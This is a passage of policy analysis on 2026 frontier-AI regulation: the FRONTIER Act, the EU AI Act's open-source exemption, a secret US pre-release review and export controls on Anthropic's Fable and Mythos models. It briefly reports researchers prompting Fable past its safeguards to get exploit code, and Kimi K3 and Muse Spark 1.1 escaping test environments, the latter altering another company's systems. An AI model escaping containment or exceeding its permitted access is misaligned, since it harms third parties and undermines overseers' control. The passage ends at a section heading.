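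The government would have more power over Moonshot's American partners. An emergency order could bind a cloud company that knew about the order and offered K3 under a contract with Moonshot, because the two companies would be acting together. It is less clear whether the order could bind an American host that had only downloaded the weights. Ordinary disclosure duties are narrower still, because they apply to the developer and a host does not take them on by running the model.

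Moonshot might still choose to comply, because a transparency report costs little compared with a training run and American business customers may want to see one. But its compliance would then depend on its interest in those customers, whereas a developer with its staff and data centres in California can expect a court to enforce a penalty.

### Where the federal bill stands

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and referrals to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December.

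The hardest part of the negotiation has been preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause would also override existing laws, and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute it targets.

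Replacing California's rules with the federal bill's would change which developers are bound as well as which government is in charge. For example, a frontier developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue and $600 million in AI spending over three years counts as large in California and must have a safety framework. The federal bill would put the same developer in its lowest tier, which requires no framework, and the July preemption clause would stop California from enforcing its own requirement.

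Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that preemption would begin immediately while the market for licensed assessors would take years to build. The bill's deadlines partly support this objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor. If the department took the full 180 days and licensed someone the next day, the assessments could begin about eighteen months after enactment. The federal duty to publish a framework would begin after a year.

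The November election changed the negotiation by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her version would replace the preemption clause with a "floor" that preserves state laws more protective than the federal one. California could then presumably go on requiring a framework from the developer with $600 million in AI spending. Someone would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective, which is not obvious when it covers more companies but requires less of each.

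Trahan may go ahead without her co-author. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. According to that report, the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. In June, the two had argued in a joint article that AI policy would last only if "written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

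Trahan had not published the new text by 29 November, so it was not yet clear whether she would keep the three tiers or the July definition of "deploy". H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If it lapses, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

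## The European Union's exemption for models under a free and open-source licence

The EU's AI Act exempts a developer from some duties if it releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. The developer does not have to document the model for regulators, provide information to firms that build on it or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Neither California's frontier law nor the proposed FRONTIER Act relieves a developer of duties for publishing its weights on permissive terms.

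According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act's rules cover anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for it.

### The duties in Articles 53 and 54

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. The guidelines also explain how to count training compute. The test is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

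Article 53 gives the provider, normally the model's developer, four main duties:

1. Keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
2. Give firms that want to build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining.
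4. Publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Article 54 also requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office on the developer's behalf.

For a free and open-source release, Article 53(2) removes the first two duties and Article 54(6) removes the need for a representative. The chart in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) shows only the exceptions to the first two duties, so a foreign developer relying on it could hire a representative it does not need.

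The other two duties remain because, according to Recital 104 of the Act's preamble, publishing a model reveals little about its training data or how the developer complied with copyright law. For example, the French company Mistral AI published the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but the model's entry in the European Open Source AI Index lists no information about its training data.

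| Duty | Free and open-source licence, no systemic risk | Other open-weight licence, no systemic risk | Systemic risk, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
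| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security under Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

Article 2(12) separately exempts AI systems, meaning applications built around models, if they are released under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover systems that are high-risk, prohibited by the Act or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The developer of an open-source tool that sorts a user's files by topic may therefore be exempt, while the developer of the general-purpose model inside it must still provide a training summary under Article 53.

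Parliament and the member states amended the Act in 2026 without changing this arrangement. The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The European Commission's *Article 53* page has the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks every amended passage and shows none in that article.

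### What the release licence must allow

Article 53(2) requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and on how to use it. The European Commission adds a third condition, that the developer does not monetise the model.

Under the guidelines, a licence does not qualify for the exemption if it permits only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, restricts users above a certain size or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A developer may require credit and may require people who pass the model on to use the same or comparable terms. It may also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate between users.

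Under Recital 103, a model is monetised if the developer charges for it, earns money through related services, or takes users' personal data for purposes other than making the software more secure or compatible. Read literally, the inclusion of services could disqualify almost every commercial developer from the exemption, since most also sell access to their models through an API. The more workable reading is that a paid service rules out the exemption only if people must buy it to get or use the model.

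"Open-weight" is a broader term than "free and open-source" because it also covers models whose licence allows only research or bars use by competitors. The Act's exemption is, however, less strict than some uses of the term "open source", because it lets the developer keep its training data and code private.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. A developer could argue in court that a mildly restrictive licence still "allows" use and distribution. But the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own reading, so the developer would risk a fine.

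### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, and a developer can contest either classification. The open-source exemption does not apply to models with this status. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and ensure that the models are safe and secure.

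The exemption assumes that a published model is already fairly transparent. Transparency can replace some paperwork, but it does not make a model safe, so under recital 104 openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt a model with systemic risk. Recital 112 adds that early notification is especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after the release.

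Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Incident tracking is harder for an open-weight developer, which may never hear about a failure on someone else's server. Protecting the weights from theft is mostly pointless once they are published, and under the EU's code of practice signatories are expected to keep up those protections only until then. The code's security commitment also doesn't apply to a developer's closed model if it is less capable than some model that anyone can download, so one company's open release can relax another's security commitments.

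### Three models

#### A small model under a permissive licence

Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* announced models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters under Apache 2.0. Suppose a company in Canada trains its own 3-billion-parameter language model and publishes it on the same terms, with the required information about architecture and use. The usual approximation gives the amount of training data at which the model would reach the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model:

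10²³ ÷ (6 × 3 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹² tokens

If the company trained on fewer than about 5.6 trillion tokens, it would normally have no duties under Article 53. If it trained on more, it would need a copyright policy and a training summary, but would not have to appoint a representative or write technical documentation. To reach 10²⁵ operations, it would need to train on 560 trillion tokens, about 36 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

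#### A licence that excludes very large companies

Suppose an American company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it under a licence that copies Llama's condition for firms with more than 700 million monthly users. Only a few firms are that large. Everyone else can download, alter and redistribute the model.

The release still fails the Commission's test, because the licence restricts users above a certain size. The company must therefore meet all four duties in Article 53 and appoint an EU representative. The release is partly a commercial offer, because the company has kept the right to charge its largest potential customers, although a small firm in Lyon can inspect the weights just as easily with or without the clause. The company can regain the exemption by deleting the clause. Either way, Article 55 would not apply unless the Commission designated the model.

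#### Mistral Large 4

Mistral released a preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them at each step. According to Mistral, it scores higher than any other Western open-weight model on an independent index, though Chinese open models lead.

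Mistral released Large 3 under an Apache licence, but Large 4 has the company's own "Ecosystem Open-Weight License", a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. People may alter the model and use it commercially, but a third-party host needs a separate commercial licence to sell access to it. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* therefore warns readers not to mistake open weights for an unrestricted licence.

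The hosting clause requires a commercial licence for a particular use, which the guidelines do not allow in a free and open-source licence. On the Commission's reading, Large 4 therefore has open weights but not a free and open-source licence, so Mistral must prepare the technical documentation and inform firms that build on the model. Mistral does not need a representative because it is based in Paris.

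Whether Article 55 also applies depends on the training compute. Mistral's documents do not give the model's classification, according to news.at. With 52 billion active parameters, Large 4 would reach the threshold for systemic risk at:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 5.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.2 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 32 trillion tokens, about twice as many as Kimi K2 was trained on. If Large 4 was trained on the same number as K2, its total would be about half the threshold, not counting any computing for later stages of training. Either classification is plausible.

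Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier. The refusal rate comes from Mistral's own tests of the model as released, and someone who modifies the model could train it to stop refusing. Only Article 55 would oblige Mistral to assess and reduce the risk of the model aiding attacks.

Mistral's choice of licence for Large 4 also suggests that the exemption is a weak incentive for a large developer. If the model is below the threshold, Mistral gave up the exemption to protect its hosting revenue. If it is above, the restrictive licence did not add to Mistral's duties under Articles 53 and 54, because the exemption was unavailable anyway. Mistral still uses the Apache licence for smaller releases, including the model announced in Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026).

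### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so many older open-weight models are not yet covered. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

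Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, publicised the requests that weekend, so the later date may be the date of the announcement.

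One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and asked for the missing summaries of training content. Virkkunen said about 10 companies received the first set and about 20 the second, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the second set alone. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* gives the Commission's total for both sets as more than 30, which fits Virkkunen's figures better than Mondaq's.

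The copyright requests matter most for the exemption, because even an exempt developer must publish a training summary. The Commission did not at first name the companies or their countries. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

The Commission has therefore probably questioned at least one open-weight developer outside Europe, since most leading Chinese developers publish weights. It has not named one, and it is not public whether the Chinese companies were asked about safety, copyright or both. OpenAI has also published the weights of some models, but the incidents that prompted the Commission's later questions to the company involved systems that OpenAI itself controlled.

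On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many AI incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that formal investigations were possible. The Commission was still gathering information in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

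### Whether the exemption should be narrower

The best argument for the exemption is that publishing a model serves some of the same purposes as documenting it, and can serve them better. A regulator that receives a closed developer's test results has to trust them or negotiate access to check them, but anyone with suitable hardware can test an open-weight model. The EU's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines, without negotiating special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which cites Politico.

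Without the exemption, a company with 500 employees could still keep a technical file up to date and pay a representative in Brussels, but a university group or a few volunteers might decide not to publish at all. Europe would then lose a model that researchers and small firms could have used. The exemption also does little to reduce safety, because it removes none of the duties in Article 55. Those duties normally don't apply to any model below 10²⁵ operations, whether open or closed. If a dangerous model falls below that threshold, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a stronger one, ending the exemption would require the developer to keep a technical file but not to reduce the danger.

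The case for narrowing the exemption starts with the limits of what outsiders can learn from a model's weights. They can measure what the model does, but they cannot recover which tests its developer ran before release or which ones it failed, and they cannot reliably work out how much computing went into training. Mistral Large 4's parameter count is public, for example, but that is not enough to determine its training compute. Applying the threshold for systemic risk therefore depends heavily on what developers declare. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims. The AI Office could start with technical documentation, but a developer that uses a free licence and declares training compute just below 10²⁵ operations does not have to write any.

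Firms that build on an exempt model also lose their right to information about it. LB.ua reports that in October a leading German technology company said it was switching from Mistral to Chinese open models. If those models qualify for the exemption, their developers need not tell the company about limitations they found in testing, beyond what they publish for everyone. The company can run its own tests, but a smaller firm may lack the staff.

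The exemption from appointing a representative is the hardest part to defend. Published weights can stand in for some documentation, but they do not give the AI Office anyone in Europe to contact. An exempt developer abroad still owes a copyright policy and a training summary, and the Office may struggle to enforce either without a representative. Lawmakers could require foreign companies above a certain revenue to appoint one and leave volunteers and universities exempt. This would make it harder for large companies to ignore a request, though it would not give the Office power over a company with no assets in Europe.

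## The US pre-release review and its exemption for open-weight models

The US government reportedly asks developers to submit their most capable closed models for testing before release, but exempts open-weight models however capable they are. The EU's open-source exemption, by contrast, never exempts developers from the safety duties that come with systemic risk. The US administration has not published the rules of its review, and most of what the public knows about the exemption comes from people who attended private briefings.

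### The executive order of June 2026

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to set up the review. They had to develop a benchmark, a classified set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other security officials.

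Unlike the compute thresholds in California and the EU, this threshold depends on what a model can do, so it could also cover a model distilled with little compute. But the threshold is secret, so developers cannot tell for themselves whether a model meets it. The order lets them ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The Congressional Research Service takes these partners to include critical infrastructure companies. Under the order, the 30 days come before this limited release, though news reports often describe them as a wait before the public launch. If a developer used all 30 days and then gave its partners a two-week preview,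 about as long as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, the public launch would come around six weeks after officials first got access.

This head start is the main benefit of the review. Agencies can learn how a model might help an attacker, and partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have it. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service warned that narrow criteria, or a review too short to find the risks, could leave gaps.

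The order's wording does not distinguish open models from closed ones, so a downloadable model that reached the threshold would be a covered frontier model. The exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote afterwards.

### What officials confirmed in August

In early August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies that Tuesday, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the White House did not have to share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified.

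All the more specific details come from unnamed sources. People briefed on the meeting of 4 August told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of those last two terms. The framework also reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes the same account of the exemption to three people. The White House had no immediate comment when Bloomberg asked, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*.

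Several newsrooms reported the exemption within a day, so officials almost certainly announced it to the companies. The exact wording is less certain, because the sources may all have been describing the same meeting. In *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) describes the test for closed models as state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking. That is narrower than the "national security risks" in Axios' account. If Ramkumar's version is right, a closed model that was mediocre at hacking would not be reviewed, even if it was dangerous in some other way.

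The sources also described how the review works. Models under review stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Tests of an early version may reveal little about the one that users get.

Companies that were not at the meeting did not learn the rules. They included most developers of open models, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), which also reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom of information request for it. The administration's defenders cite national security and say the document is still changing, according to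 the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told the same outlet that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. Because the framework is secret, exempt developers also cannot tell what would end their exemption.

The results are confidential too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor a company has to publish them, or even say whether a review took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Altman mentioned it in an interview, where he called the process "productive".

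### Chinese models

Ramkumar describes an exemption for open models made by American companies. Officials told those companies that their Chinese rivals' open models would not face the tests either, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The exemption concedes less to China than it seems to, because the review is voluntary and Moonshot is unlikely to hand an unreleased model to American intelligence officials. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Once the weights are public, American officials can download and test them without permission, as the EU's Joint Research Centre does, but by then attackers can download them too.

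The federal centre that would naturally run such tests is small. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Independent en Español, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

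The administration has considered other ways to deal with Chinese models. In 2025 it looked at allowing American companies to host them only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It has also weighed trade restrictions on the developers and an official warning against using their models. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against companies that stole intellectual property through distillation.

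A milder idea surfaced in November, when officials were discussing whether to require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. The requirement would apply to Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through approved American providers.

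That would put a disclosure duty on the user of a model instead of its developer, and American authorities could enforce it without China's cooperation. Customers would learn where a model came from but not how well it can hack. The chairs of two House committees want to go further and bar federal agencies and their contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times. As of mid-November, the US government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

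### Whether the exemption could end

At the August meeting, officials told companies that they were considering whether to include open models later, according to people who spoke to the Daily Signal. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), in which China's state news agency summarizes American reports, says that an exempt model might have to undergo review if its capabilities advanced substantially. Nine days after the meeting, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier level.

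Officials could change the exemption without Congress or a new executive order, since it appears only in their own framework. By late November, there was no public sign that they had. When Reuters asked about open-weight models on 24 November, a White House official described "strong support" for them as the administration's "clear and long-standing policy", and the resulting article in The Straits Times still described the summer's decision as current. An unannounced change would be hard to detect because outsiders cannot see the framework's text.

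The administration tightened its handling of closed models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico story relayed by Reuters and published by CNA as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. If an open-weight developer skips the American review, British testers get access at the same time as everyone else, on the day the model is published.

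### Reasons for the exemption

The administration has not published a justification for the exemption, but officials and companies have defended open-weight models in general. The most prominent defence is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a three-page letter dated 24 July. It argues that the developers of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many US military systems, created a shared foundation of knowledge on which later engineers could build. It says open-weight models extend that foundation by making advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

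The open-weights letter had 25 signatories at first, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Hugging Face (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). By 2 August it had 235, including Amazon and OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Four days earlier, news reports had described a renewed push inside the administration to ban Chinese models.

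A developer can submit a model for a voluntary test and still publish the weights, so an argument against bans does not automatically justify an exemption from testing. The letter supports the exemption only if the review restricts developers in practice, and there is some reason to think it does. Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, and a month's wait in a high-security environment would be harder on a start-up than on Google.

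Officials have also stressed the benefits of open models for small businesses. According to the Reuters article in The Straits Times, the administration supports open models because they give start-ups cheaper and more dependable options. A start-up that runs its own copy does not have to worry that its supplier will raise the price or, as happened with Fable in June, lose permission to offer the model.

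The third consideration is competition with China. American businesses already use Chinese open models because they are cheap and perform well enough. If the review delayed American open models, some customers might choose a Chinese one that no American official had reviewed. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told a conference in August that open-source AI had a "tremendous role". He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption.

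The China argument also counts against the framework as a whole. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". An American closed model may have to wait for a review while a Chinese open one reaches the same customers immediately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

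The exemption makes a difference only for open-weight models that are good enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models, because the order's threshold would leave out weaker models anyway. A head start for defenders would be most useful with these more capable models. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models did not yet match the most advanced American ones, and a weaker open model is unlikely to surprise officials who have already examined a stronger closed one. This might suggest that the exemption does little harm, but weaker models would not need a separate exemption to be left out.

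### The objections of Amodei and MacCarthy

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics accused it of trying to protect its closed models from competition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a blog post on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Quartz (2026). He does support mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

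Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the industry's campaign to the release of Kimi K3, an open model that nearly matched the best American models. Bloomberg noted that the August exemption was a setback for Amodei. His company has a financial interest in the outcome, and large developers can absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. However, the tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's own products.

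Amodei's main example is his fear that a capable enough model could help someone use publicly available material to spread an infectious disease. Extending the current review to open models would not fully address this concern, because the benchmark in the June order measures cyber abilities. Even a closed model could go through the review without being tested on viruses.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea and thinks the industry campaign "overshot its mark". He argues that ordinary use of any highly capable model creates foreseeable risks, and that a company should have to reduce them whether or not it makes a separate business decision to publish the weights. He notes that Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment, although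 it did not break into anyone else's systems.

Opponents say such tests are pointless for open models because users can remove the safeguards within minutes, so the version that officials approve would differ from the one that criminals use. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is only partly convincing, because a closed developer can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job, and distillation means training a new model.

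The order's benchmark measures what a model can do, and removing the safeguards does not make a model worse at hacking. If anything, officials should test an open model with its safeguards off, since some users will run it that way. Defenders would then know what to prepare for, even if nobody could make the safeguards last.

MacCarthy also wants the government to block models that fail their tests, with the help of model hubs and cloud companies. He thinks the United States would have more influence in safety talks with China if every model had to meet American safety rules to enter the US market. The present review could not give it that influence, because the review has no published pass mark and developers can decline to take part.

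### Meta's Muse Spark

MacCarthy uses Meta, which makes both open-weight and closed models, to show how the exemption could produce odd results. Meta began offering Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, through an API on 9 July 2026. During cybersecurity tests, the model got onto the internet because Irregular, the outside company running the tests, had misconfigured the environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed the breach on 5 August.

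When MacCarthy wrote on 13 August, Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He found it senseless that this plan should excuse 1.2 from the testing that a closed version would need. The comparison holds even if Meta drops the plan. Once Meta has finished a model that meets the secret threshold, officials would ask to examine it only if the company keeps the weights. Meta could then still correct any fault they missed, but if it published the weights, it could not correct the copies that people had already downloaded.

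Before release, the open-weight and closed versions of a model can be the same file on the same machines, so a misconfigured test environment is equally dangerous whether or not the developer plans to release the weights. The August framework might not have prevented the Muse Spark breach, though, because it reportedly covers models that are nearly ready for release, and a company's own tests can go wrong much earlier.

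The contrast may also be smaller in practice than MacCarthy suggests. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit even its closed models, because they might not be state of the art. Neither version would then undergo review. In any case, Muse Spark 1.1 had already been public for almost four weeks when companies saw the framework.

A staged release, in which a developer offers a model through its API before publishing the weights, would be harder to classify. Mistral did this with Large 4 for about three weeks, and an American developer could do the same with a more capable model. If officials treat such a model as closed until the weights are out, they can review it before the first launch. If they go by the developer's stated plans, a company could avoid the review by promising to publish the weights, then keep the model closed. The reported definition does not specify which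 approach applies. California's law and the proposed FRONTIER Act mostly avoid this problem because they cover both open-weight and closed releases.

### The accord of 29 September

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 binds only its signatories. A company's promises can in principle cover both its open and closed models, whereas the August framework reportedly exempts open ones. If a new developer trained a closed model with exceptional hacking abilities, the model would meet the framework's definition and the developer could expect a request from the government, but the accord would not apply to the developer unless it signed.

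## Export licences and the exclusion for published weights

Export law is binding, unlike the American pre-release review and the September accord, which are voluntary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. The law stops applying to a model's weights once the developer has published them, so the government could suspend a closed model while a downloadable one with similar abilities stayed available.

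### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the finding. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused.

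On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

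The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving American citizens and permanent residents, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users worldwide. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people can sign up for such services with little more than an email address, disguise their location with cheap software, and forward a model's answers to anyone.

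The government then relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions, but that limit now depended on Anthropic's continuing arrangement with the government rather than on a licence requirement.

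By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, so it is unclear whether the government made any of them a condition.

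The two sides never agreed on how serious the problem was. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If Anthropic is right, the government suspended Fable over something people could already do with a downloadable model. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only what was in the report, not everything Fable might have done with its safeguards bypassed.

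### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

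The June letter was lawful only if the regulations covered the two models and giving a foreigner access to them counted as exporting them. An export usually means sending something out of the country, but releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". An engineer in California who shows a controlled chip design to a French colleague may need a licence, even if the design never leaves the building.

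#### The case that it is not

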